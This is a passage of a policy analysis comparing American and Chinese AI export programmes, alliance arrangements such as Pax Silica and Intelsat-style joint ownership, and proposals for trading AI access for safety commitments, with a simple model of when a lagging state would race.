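Many of the detailed rules concern where the technology comes from. The lead company must be American. The government presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51% of its value originates in the United States. That could be hard because a Taiwanese foundry makes most advanced chips, but the Commerce Department can accept a package that falls short. Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company that owns the model. A consortium may offer a foreign open-weight model if an American company deploys and supports it, but it may not offer a Chinese one. Chinese companies can't take part even as local subcontractors.

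An exception allows a foreign "national champion" to supply the main hardware or the model for a package in its own country. A Brazilian developer could supply the model in a package for Brazil, but not in one for Chile. This gives partner countries with some AI industry of their own a reason to join, although the American government decides case by case whether to grant the exception.

These conditions apply to the sellers. The call doesn't require buyers to give up Chinese technology, so a country could buy American chips through the programme and run Alibaba's Qwen on them, unless its contract or the export licence ruled that out. Consortia had to explain how their packages would serve the American national interest, but training local workers and addressing a lack of electricity and fibre connections were optional. A development agency would probably have required both.

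US diplomats offer a selected consortium's package to foreign buyers as part of what the American AI Exports Program's website calls a "menu", and officials may review its export licences sooner. Other support listed in the executive order includes loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, feasibility studies and political risk insurance, which can cover a company's losses if a foreign government seizes its property. None of this help is certain, because each lending agency applies its own rules and a selected package can still fail to get a licence.

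Public finance is also small compared with what the companies spend. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that advised the government on the programme, estimates that the two agencies likely to provide the loans can commit about $305 billion over six years. That money also has to cover energy, transport and other projects. The largest American cloud companies were expecting to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Even if all the agencies' money went to AI, the average of $51 billion a year would be less than 8% of that amount.

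The programme started slowly. The order allowed 90 days to set it up, but companies couldn't apply until April 2026. *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (Axios, 2026) described the launch as delayed and sometimes confused. Consortia submitted 78 applications by the deadline (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion*, 2026). On 16 November, the Commerce Department named the first 33 packages, including one led by the software company Salesforce (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). A second phase opened for applications on 30 November. It lets companies seek help with a single deal and supply only the layers the customer wants.

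Official pages now often use "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI". The office that receives applications, called the National AI Center in April, is now the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The new term doesn't mean the products have changed. Salesforce's package, for example, consists of cloud services, data management and software agents for office work.

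### China's principles, organisation and free models

China's offer relies less on government-backed sales. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum for countries taking part in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Under its principles, all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and developing countries should have more say in governing AI and get help to catch up. Suppliers should also respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. The initiative opposes exclusive blocs and attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development. China has an interest in that last principle because American export controls restrict its access to chips.

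An action plan followed in July 2025. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Digital Watch, 2025) describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". On the same day, the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the organization as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide".

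Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and works by "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". Its headquarters are in Shanghai. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among its objectives. The ministry's official summary gives no budget or voting rule and mentions no duty to supply chips, models or money, so recipient governments have little basis so far for planning around the organisation's help.

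The World AI Cooperation Organization has a broad membership. Its first signatories include twelve Asian countries and ten African ones, along with others such as Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

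Some of these countries had little to lose by joining. Iran, Russia and Venezuela, for example, had no access to ChatGPT even before China proposed the organisation. Brazil and Indonesia are better evidence of the organisation's appeal, because American companies want to sell to both. But as far as the official summary shows, signing doesn't commit either country to Chinese technology, so it may just be an easy way to stay on good terms with Beijing.

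China has also pledged 5,000 training places over five years. If the other 37 founding members shared them equally, each would get about 27 a year. That could give a small country's ministries a useful group of specialists, but it would make little difference to the workforce of Brazil or Indonesia. Training also introduces foreign officials to Chinese colleagues and products, which would help China even if it attached no conditions.

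The open-weight models have probably reached far more people than the organisation has, and they don't require governments to sign anything. They attract users but do little to win China other governments' votes, because people can keep using a downloaded model even if their government criticises China. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models, so it's unclear how much of this sharing is foreign policy.

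### How the two offers differ

| Design choice | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What to share | Chips, cloud services, models and applications, mostly for sale, with possible public finance | Open-weight models, training and a forum for cooperation |
| With whom | Buyers in markets that companies propose, with some preference for contested ones | Governments that join the organisation; anyone who downloads a model |
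| On what conditions | No Chinese suppliers in the package; compliance with American export controls | No political conditions in the official summary of the agreement |
| Under whose control | The American supplier's for cloud services; partly the buyer's for hardware it owns | The user's for downloaded models; the organisation has its headquarters in China |
| For how long | As long as the contract and any licence last | Five years for the training places; indefinitely for a downloaded model |

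The American offer suits a country that can pay and wants a system that works soon. The Chinese offer suits a country that has engineers who can adapt a free model and can find somewhere to run it. Because chips are China's weak point, many governments may sensibly run Chinese models on American hardware. The United States would then gain revenue and some control over supply, while Chinese developers would gain users and influence over how software works.

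China's seemingly more generous terms are weak evidence of generosity, because extra downloads cost almost nothing to provide and an organisation with 38 members brings China diplomatic standing for the cost of a headquarters and some training. The American programme is more openly self-interested, but it also offers help with things that are expensive to provide, such as data centres.

Each country also has a different way of spreading its standards. American packages must include a description of the cybersecurity standards they would meet, whether American or comparable frameworks, so a customer adopts the standards by buying the product. China's organisation could instead let its members negotiate common rules, which would give smaller countries more of a say if the voting rules allowed it. Purchases will probably spread standards faster, since a ministry can sign a contract in months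 while 38 governments may take years to agree.

### Deals that would have happened anyway

American critics of the programme mostly accept its aim but doubt it will work. Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published before the application deadline, warned that the programme risked "mostly claiming credit for deals U.S. firms were going to close anyway". The first project marketed under it was an AI data centre in South Korea, a close ally with an advanced technology sector and established American suppliers. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so a further contract in one of them might owe little to the programme.

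A sponsor seeking influence and a development agency define additionality, the difference a programme makes, differently. Suppose the government helps with 100 deals. In 70 of them the customer would have bought the same American products anyway, in 20 it would have waited a few years, and in 10 it would have bought from China. The programme could truthfully announce 100 deals, but a development agency would count only the 20 customers who got AI sooner, and a sponsor seeking influence would count the 10 won from China.

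Official figures on export promotion rarely reflect these distinctions. IFP cites a figure from the US Trade and Development Agency that each dollar it spent in the 2024 financial year generated $231 in American exports. The return would be that high only if none of those exports would have happened without the agency. IFP suggests more useful measures for the programme, such as how long data centres take to open, how much of their capacity customers use, and whether customers renew their cloud contracts. These would help identify projects that were announced but delivered little, though they still wouldn't show what customers would have done without American help.

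Just Security proposes testing additionality, meaning whether a deal needs the programme's help to go ahead, before giving it support. A company would have to name the obstacle blocking the deal and explain why the programme's tools would remove it. If an Indonesian bank wants an American system but can't borrow at a reasonable rate, a loan guarantee may make the purchase possible. If the bank has already chosen the supplier and raised the money, the guarantee just makes the deal cheaper. Companies have a reason to exaggerate their difficulties, so officials would also need to check with the customer.

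The main advice on choosing countries is to concentrate on large markets that haven't settled on American or Chinese technology. IFP suggests Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and would spend little on the European Union, where American companies are already strong, or on the Gulf, where American efforts are well advanced. Just Security recommends that the government publish a list of priority markets. The call for proposals named no countries, but said a package would generally have a stronger case where American involvement could sway a choice between American technology and a rival's.

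This advice is hard to follow. Undecided countries often stay undecided on purpose, because they get better terms by keeping both suppliers interested. Just Security also acknowledges that the deals that most need government help are the most likely to fail commercially. Microsoft's planned data centre in Kenya, for example, has reportedly stalled. If the American government had paid for it, the project would have passed the additionality test, but the building might still have ended up empty.

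American policy also makes it harder for some of the recommended countries to buy chips. Three days after Commerce named the 33 packages, its Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau cited a higher-than-normal risk that the chips would be diverted. Companies with headquarters in the United States don't need the licence if they meet reporting requirements. An Indonesian cloud company would therefore need a licence for chips that Amazon could install in Jakarta without one.

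This rule may serve both security and sales. An American cloud company can check who its customers are and cut off those who misuse its computers, which is harder once a foreign company owns the chips. IFP recommends American-run cloud services partly for this reason, but also values them because they tie commercial success to "long-term dependence on American infrastructure". A government that reads that phrase may conclude that the security rule is meant to keep it dependent, even if the fear of smuggling is genuine.

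Brazil and Indonesia had joined China's organisation four months earlier, so the licence rule can't explain why they joined. But the rule could still lead them to rely on the organisation more. The United States could reduce that risk by publishing what a country must do to leave the list, such as inspecting shipments or sharing records of who owns its data centres. A country that met the conditions could buy chips more freely, and the United States would get the help it wants in preventing diversion.

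Giving partners more control over what they buy can also reduce suspicion. Just Security suggests that American officials help a foreign government write down its needs, then pass on every eligible bid and let that government choose. Public lenders would support whichever bid it picked. IFP recommends data centres inside the partner's territory where sovereignty is a concern, hardware that protects data while it is in use, and tools that let the partner test American models for itself. With these changes, the United States would give up some influence over each customer in the hope of winning more customers.

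### Do such offers buy alignment?

Selling a country AI doesn't necessarily make it an ally. No AI programme is old enough to show how it affects recipients' foreign policy, so the most useful evidence comes from earlier kinds of aid. Aid can improve opinion of the donor country, but the evidence that it changes a government's general foreign policy is much weaker.

One of the clearest successes is PEPFAR, the American programme that has paid for HIV treatment and prevention abroad since 2003. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Wood, 2014) compared this aid with survey answers about the United States. Because the aid might have gone to countries that already liked America, the researchers predicted how much each country would receive from the severity of its HIV epidemic, which was unlikely to affect opinion of the United States except through the aid. They found that the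 aid substantially improved opinion, and argued that such aid works when it is targeted, sustained, effective and visible.

In a simpler comparison in 2015, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found that approval of the United States averaged 68% in PEPFAR countries and 46% worldwide between 2007 and 2011. Most PEPFAR countries are in Africa, where many people already had a favourable view of the United States, so the programme probably accounts for only part of the 22-point difference.

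Public approval doesn't reliably bring diplomatic support. In March 2022, the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which the United States strongly backed. Eight of PEPFAR's 15 original focus countries (53%) voted in favour, compared with 141 of all 193 UN members (73%). Six of the other focus countries abstained and one did not vote, although the United States had paid for life-saving treatment in these countries for nearly two decades. The 15 countries might have supported the American position even less without the aid, and many had long-standing ties to Russia.

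An experiment in Bangladesh helps explain why. *Foreign Aid, Foreign Policy, and Domestic Government Legitimacy* (Dietrich, Mahmud and Winters, 2018) describes a national survey that told some respondents that the United States had paid for a health project. Few people recognised USAID's logo. Learning who had paid slightly improved respondents' general view of the United States but didn't change their opinions on foreign policy. It also made them more confident in their local authorities, so some of the credit went to politicians who hadn't paid for the project.

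Chinese aid seems to have won less popularity in Africa than American aid. In *Foreign Aid and Soft Power* (2022), Blair, Marty and Roessler compared how opinion changed near aid projects and further away in 38 African countries. Chinese aid did not increase support for China and may have reduced it, while American aid appeared to increase support for the United States. This may be partly because China has financed many roads and large buildings, which can bring disruption and complaints about foreign workers, whereas the United States has spent heavily on health.

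Countries that vote with China at the UN tend to get more Chinese aid. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) examined China's financing of African countries and estimated that a country voting with China an extra 10% of the time would get 86% more Chinese aid on average. China's more commercial loans depended less on politics. The aid estimate suggests that China rewards governments that agree with it, but it doesn't show that aid changed how any country voted.

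Benefits may be better at winning a single decision that both sides can observe. Between 2016 and January 2024, ten of the 22 states that recognised Taiwan switched to Beijing, often with the prospect of Chinese trade, loans or investment. Nicaragua switched on 9 December 2021, and the first 200,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine donated by China arrived three days later. The gift was too small to explain the decision on its own, but it showed other governments how quickly China would reward a switch.

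*Vaccine Diplomacy* (Barham, Daly and colleagues, 2023) used surveys in six Latin American countries and found that vaccine deliveries also increased people's trust in the governments of the countries the vaccines came from. Latin American governments bought many of their doses, so a sponsor may not need to give a product away to earn goodwill, which is encouraging for a programme that mostly sells AI. But people were vaccinated during an emergency and knew which vaccine they had been given, and few will care as much about the software in a tax office.

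Threatening to withhold a product can work faster than giving it. In June 2021, the Associated Press reported that Ukraine had taken its name off an international statement about human rights in Xinjiang. Diplomats said China had threatened to block at least 500,000 vaccine doses bound for Ukraine. A sponsor of AI could carry out a similar threat within hours by suspending a cloud service. But each threat would give other customers a reason to look for a second supplier, which would reduce the sponsor's influence over them later.

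AI packages may earn less goodwill than medicine because their origin is harder to see. A patient whose doctor uses an American model through a local company's software may never learn who made it. Labelling the software as American could help in some countries and do harm in others. France, for example, argued for years about keeping a government health database on Microsoft's cloud before moving it to a French supplier. A sponsor that wants public approval therefore has reason to advertise its role, but one that wants a contract from a cautious ministry may do better to let a local company take the credit.

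A sponsor that wants a government's cooperation should ask for something specific and check that it happens. For example, the United States could offer Malaysia discounted computing capacity in yearly instalments in return for inspecting a set share of advanced chip shipments. Each instalment would follow the previous year's inspections, and the contract would let the United States suspend instalments only if Malaysia failed to carry out the inspections. To judge whether the offer had changed anything, the United States would need to know how many shipments Malaysia inspected before the offer, and whether inspections also rose in a similar country that received no discount.

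## Designing for sharing among allies at the AI frontier

A leading state has a different reason to share with allies that supply something its own AI industry lacks. American AI companies rely on a Taiwanese foundry and Dutch machines for their chips, and they want Norwegian electricity and Gulf capital. The leading state also benefits when allies limit their sales to its rivals. In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warned that if Washington restricted chip sales to its allies too tightly, Japan and the Netherlands might relax their own limits on selling chip-making equipment to China.

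In a programme of this kind, an ally's share depends on what it contributes rather than on what it needs. Banjo (2026) reports in *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group* that when Norway was about to join this American-led supply pact in May 2026, the US official in charge praised its mineral reserves and its sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest. Norway would be a low priority for a development agency, which allocates aid by need.

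An ally's contribution can be worth much more than the money it spends. Suppose a joint project is worth $100 billion if every member takes part. It would be worth $40 billion without Dutch machines but $98 billion without a Norwegian loan, because someone else would lend most of the money. The Netherlands could then bargain for far more than Norway, even if Norway put in more money.

### Tiered access and the AI diffusion rule

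The Biden administration tried to write a ranking of countries into export law in its last days. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 put every country into one of three groups. A small group of close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not buy them at all. The rest of the world could buy enough for most commercial uses but not for the very largest computing clusters. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe the main limits on this middle group:

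- A company could import the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year without a licence.
- A country could receive up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States.
- A large cloud provider that met strict security standards could exceed the country limit, but it could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one of these countries and 25% in the whole group.

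The gift of 10,000 chips imagined earlier would have used a fifth of a middle-group country's three-year limit. A smuggler could have imported slightly more than 10,000 chips in one year through six shell companies, each staying under the licence threshold. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy therefore wanted to lower the threshold to about 300 chips.

The rule offended countries that considered themselves close allies. India, Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were in the middle group. According to Evertiq's *EU concerned about US restrictions on AI chips*, two senior EU officials protested that the limits covered only some member states. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. A government could negotiate a higher limit, but the rule didn't mention any way to move into the top group. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had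 to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, saying it would burden companies and harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would have kept the tiers, admitted more allies to the top one and told the others they could earn promotion. They expected that controls on individual smuggling hotspots would only move the smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to Latin America, and lead to further rounds of controls. The licence requirement of November 2026, which covers four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, fits that prediction. The other alternative, a separate deal with each country, takes a lot of officials' time. The Biden administration spent months helping to arrange a single agreement between Microsoft and G42.

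### Pax Silica, a pact without fixed shares

The Trump administration's main arrangement with its allies is Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of everything AI depends on, from minerals to data centres. Seven countries founded it in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Many of the signatories have an obvious contribution to make.

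| Member | What it can contribute |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's chip-making machines |
| Sweden and Finland | Network equipment from Ericsson and Nokia |
| United Arab Emirates | Investment, including from the state-owned fund Mubadala |
| Kazakhstan | Minerals |
| Philippines | Sites for refining minerals and packaging chips |
| Panama | A canal that carries about 3% of the world's maritime trade |

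Members promise little in return. The *Pax Silica Declaration* says that they "will endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to all layers of AI technology. It also encourages cooperation on investment screening and on protecting sensitive technology. It specifies no quantity of chips and no procedure for resolving disputes, and Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described it as non-binding. A country's contribution therefore helps it join, but nothing in the text determines how much access it receives.

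This vagueness mattered most to the European Union. France delayed the start of negotiations in March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission*. Euronews (2026) reported that French critics described the pact as an attempt to colonise Europe. Eastern member states worried more about getting chips and wanted guarantees of supply, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*. Agence Europe reported that the European Commission planned to ask the United States to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. The Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, less than two weeks after the American government had cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models.

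At the summit where the EU joined, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. They pledged to regulate AI in ways that favour innovation, expand access to computing power and explore jointly exporting packages of AI technology, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The United States also announced Pax Pass, a scheme to speed trusted members' AI goods through Panama. In August, the State Department said it would seek to commit up to $50 million to the system for verifying those shipments, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

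Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no public record of a grant for the Panama project by 17 November. The government had said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but the article couldn't establish how much of that it had spent. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results so far, and warns that it won't keep partners away from Chinese technology unless they see clear benefits.

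An inner circle may now be forming. On 15 November, ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco that proposed five working groups on subjects such as advanced AI adoption and technology security. No EU country signed, not even the Netherlands, whose contribution, ASML's machines, is probably the hardest of any member's to replace.

The Emirati company G42 has proposed a system that would continuously show where American chips in its data centres are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. This could make a firmer bargain possible, in which an ally offers this evidence in return for a guaranteed supply and each government knows the other's obligations. For example, the United States might promise the Emirates licences for 100,000 chips a year for five years, with 12 months' notice of any reduction unless the system detected a diversion.

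### Project Glasswing and access to restricted models

Some models are too dangerous to share widely but very useful to the people who defend important computer systems. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. By June, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each new organisation had to meet the company's security requirements first.

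Anthropic chose the organisations by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours companies whose software other organisations use around the world. Bolivia has about 12 million people, so its electricity operator would fall far short however badly it needed help. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. All 14 were friendly to the United States, and all except India were high-income.

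Countries outside the scheme still benefit. If a German partner fixes a flaw in a widely used database, a Bolivian bank that uses it is safer once it installs the update. But nobody in the scheme will check software that the bank wrote for itself, and the bank may not have long to check it. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. It also said the main bottleneck was now checking and fixing flaws, since models could find them faster than people could deal with them. An ally with skilled security engineers could therefore contribute a lot to a scheme like this without owning any chips.

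Access goes to the chosen organisations, not to their governments. In July 2026, French and German organisations were reportedly already in the scheme, but the European Commission was still discussing access to Mythos with Anthropic. In the meantime, the Commission had access to an OpenAI cybersecurity model. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, says the US Commerce Department can withdraw access when it sees fit. An ally therefore has to satisfy both a company and a foreign government, without a formal vote in the decisions of either.

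### A jointly owned frontier project

Allies would have more say if they owned part of the project that built the models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies would build computing clusters and train frontier models together. They would start with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance and training one model. If the pilot went well, they would build larger clusters and eventually bring in the remaining private and national projects.

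The first advantage is that allies would share the cost. Belfield estimated that by 2030 a leading training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, at least as many as the world has today, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. This argument is somewhat less persuasive now that the largest American cloud companies invest that much in a year without money from allied governments. Belfield also accepts that the case for the project would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power.

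Access to the allies' resources is a stronger argument for including them. They control most of the chip supply chain outside the United States, and some have skilled researchers or plentiful electricity. If the United States excluded them, they could threaten to build a rival project. Belfield doubts they would carry out this threat, since Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, but thinks it might be credible enough to get them included.

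Belfield also expects a joint project to be safer. Companies and governments that had invested in it would want to see risk assessments and test results, and no single leader could easily order a reckless training run in secret. This openness might also reassure rivals. Belfield compares company, national and allied projects on seven criteria and ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy. The allied project comes second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and the low ranking for feasibility could outweigh all the others.

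The leading state would give up the most, because it would have to share decisions, secrets and benefits. Belfield considers three voting systems: unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted partly by funding, as at the World Bank. Each could lead to deadlock or let the others outvote the United States, so Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could still object or leave.

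Leaving would be a weak threat in practice. Belfield would put the clusters in the United States and have American security agencies guard them, to protect the project from spies. If Japan paid $20 billion towards a cluster in Texas and then left, the chips would stay in Texas. Under one option in Belfield's plan, the project would send a copy of each finished model to a licensed organisation in every member country. A member that left could then keep running the last model it received, if the agreement allowed this, but every extra copy would give spies another target.

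The division of benefits could follow the F-35 fighter programme, which Belfield considers the closest precedent. The United States leads the programme, and its partners fall into three tiers according to how much they pay. A partner's tier affects how much technology it receives, which contracts its companies can bid for and how early it gets its aircraft. The programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

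### Intelsat's shares and votes

Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites, shows how joint ownership can work when one country starts far ahead. In the early 1960s, the United States had the best satellites and rockets, but an American satellite was of little use for calls to France unless France built a ground station. Eleven countries set up Intelsat in 1964 under interim rules, and permanent rules replaced these in 1973.

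| | Interim rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| What set each member's share | Forecasts of international telephone traffic | Actual use of the satellites, with regular updates |
| American share | 61%, with a floor of 50.6% | No guaranteed minimum |
| Votes | In proportion to shares | In proportion to shares, but at most 40% for any member |
| Passing a major decision | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 percentage points from others | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
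| Manager | Comsat, the American member company | Comsat at first, then the organisation's own staff |

A member's share determined how much capital it had to provide, how much of the revenue it received and how many votes it had. At first, the United States could block any major decision but could not pass one alone. After 1973, it needed at least three other governors to help it block one, because all but three of the governors could pass a decision, whatever their shares.

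The American share fell because other countries' use grew faster. Suppose American traffic doubled from 61 units to 122 while the other members' traffic grew fivefold, from 39 to 195. The American share would fall to 38%. The actual share fell to roughly a quarter by the early 1980s and was around a fifth for much of the 1990s, when Intelsat had more than 140 members. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

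The United States accepted this decline partly because it gained from a larger network. Its allies helped pay for the satellites, and American companies won most of the early contracts to build them. Small countries benefited too, because they could join with a tiny investment and paid the same rate for a circuit as everyone else. The same formula could work for a shared AI cluster. Each ally would pay for the cluster and vote on its use in proportion to its share of the computing time.

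Persuading the leader to accept it would be harder, because a frontier model might give an ally a military advantage over the United States, which a telephone circuit did not. Allies would also have to divide a limited supply of computing time, whereas each extra caller made the telephone network more useful to everyone already on it. A leading state might accept a falling share of ordinary computing time but insist on a permanent veto over dangerous training runs and the release of models. The founding agreement could list those decisions separately to keep the veto from gradually spreading to others.

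### How arrangements among allies fail

Allies may contribute for years and then lose access. Britain and Canada gave scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, but the United States shut them out of nuclear cooperation after the war, and Britain built its own bomb. Turkey paid more than $1 billion into the F-35 programme and made parts for the aircraft, but the United States removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. In AI, Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco declaration on 15 November 2026. Four days later, it was on the list of countries whose companies need a licence for advanced American chips.

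The American government may have had good security reasons in the last two cases. But an ally that can't predict such decisions has reason to keep its own alternatives, and then it contributes less. "We'll build around what we can't," a manager at the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios, describing how governments were responding to American restrictions. A joint agreement could reduce this uncertainty by specifying when a member can be suspended and what happens to the money it has paid in.

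Disputes over who decides can be just as damaging. In the 1970s, the United States would launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites only if their owners didn't use them commercially, which protected Intelsat from competition. The episode strengthened the case for a European rocket, Ariane, which later took much of the commercial launch market from American companies. In July 2026, an Emirati official made a similar complaint about AI controls, asking for trusted partners to help shape them "rather than having something that gets imposed".

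Countries outside an alliance can also form their own. In 1971, the Soviet Union and eight other communist countries founded Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat and gave each member an equal vote. China's World AI Cooperation Organization may become a similar alternative to Pax Silica, although China proposed it five months before Pax Silica began, so it can't have been a response to the pact. Intersputnik stayed much smaller than Intelsat, which let in almost any country that wanted to join and also sold circuits to non-members. A frontier AI project couldn't safely admit everyone, but it could sell outsiders access to its less dangerous models at the price its members pay.

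## Designing to secure safety commitments and slow a race

A sponsor that wants safer AI needs the cooperation of the countries most able to build dangerous systems, even if they are its rivals. It can offer them benefits in return for accepting safety rules or not building certain systems. Few countries have much to give up in return. Bolivia, for example, has no frontier AI project to stop, although a country like it could still matter if it hosted a large data centre or smugglers moved chips through it.

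A leading state could use the bargain to build a coalition with common safety rules, or to protect its own lead so that it has time to slow down and test its models. To protect its lead, it might give a rival defensive software in return for a promise not to train the riskiest models or steal the leader's own. It might also offer money or military protection to the allies that supply its chips. A lead protected this way makes the world safer only if the leader then slows down instead of building as fast as it can.

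### Proposals for a safety bargain

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) sets out the fullest plan for a coalition. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and use export controls and other tools to stop non-members from undercutting them. The benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation. O'Keefe wants recipients to help design the offer from the start, and suggests they might choose between subsidised access to models, computing capacity reserved for running them, help adapting them to local needs, and cash.

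Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, also describe an international "Frontier AI Collaborative", a public-private partnership that would buy or develop advanced systems and distribute them. Governments could earn access by regulating AI more strictly or limiting its military use. Countries might also fear losing a race less, because the loser would still have good AI. But Ho and colleagues say the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI in non-peaceful ways, and those may be the states whose restraint matters most.

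Access to trade is another incentive. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. GovAI's summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, compares the plan with the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. Countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Certified countries would also have to restrict their AI trade with uncertified ones, so each new member would make staying out more expensive.

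| Proposal | What a country gets | What it accepts | What it loses by breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a leader's lead | Defensive tools, money or protection | Limits on its own frontier projects, or help with the supply chain | Later benefits |
| Chips for Peace | Model access, computing capacity, technical help or cash | Domestic safety rules and export controls | Access to frontier chips and models |
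| Frontier AI Collaborative | Use of the Collaborative's systems | Stricter regulation or limits on military AI | Membership and access |
| Certification | Trade with certified countries | International standards, enforced at home | Export markets |

Some evidence supports the certification plan. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites research by Hoffman and others which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. But a poor country could lose export markets because it lacks trained regulators to enforce the rules, so a fair scheme would pay for those regulators first. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a powerful state could introduce new trade controls just so it can offer to relax them.

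Expulsion from a chip-sharing scheme would be a weak threat against China, because American export controls already restrict its access to advanced chips. The United States could offer to relax those controls, but the extra chips would also improve China's chances if it later decided to race.

### When a lagging state would accept

A simple calculation helps to show what an offer has to achieve. A state that is behind will race if

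pV + (1 − p)L − c > qs + (1 − q)L

where:

- p is its chance of winning the race
- V is the value of winning
- L is what the loser gets by default
- c is the cost of racing
- s is the share of benefits that the leader promises in return for restraint
- q is the chance that the leader keeps the promise.

If the winner's prize is worth 100, the loser gets nothing, racing costs 5, and an actor has a 20% chance of winning, the expected value of racing is 15. The table compares different offers with that value.

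| Situation | Value of racing | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| A share of 20, with a 90% chance that the leader pays | 15 | 18 |
| The same share, with a 60% chance that the leader pays | 15 | 12 |
| 90% chance of payment, but shared technology raises the chance of winning to 30% | 25 | 18 |
| 90% chance of payment, but the loser of a race gets 10 anyway | 23 | 19 |
| 60% chance of payment, with trade limits that add 10 to the cost of racing | 5 | 12 |

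With a share of 20, the lagging state needs to believe that payment is at least 75% likely. A leader that can't inspire such confidence could promise more, but a bigger promise is more tempting to break. If the leader shares technology that raises the other state's chance of winning to 30%, a share of 20 isn't enough even when payment is certain. This is the main reason to be careful about sharing chips and training methods with a rival.

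An unconditional gift can also backfire, because a lagging state has less to fear from racing and losing if the leader will help it anyway. A sponsor may have excellent development reasons for unconditional help, but it shouldn't expect such help to slow a race by giving the lagging state a reason to hold back.

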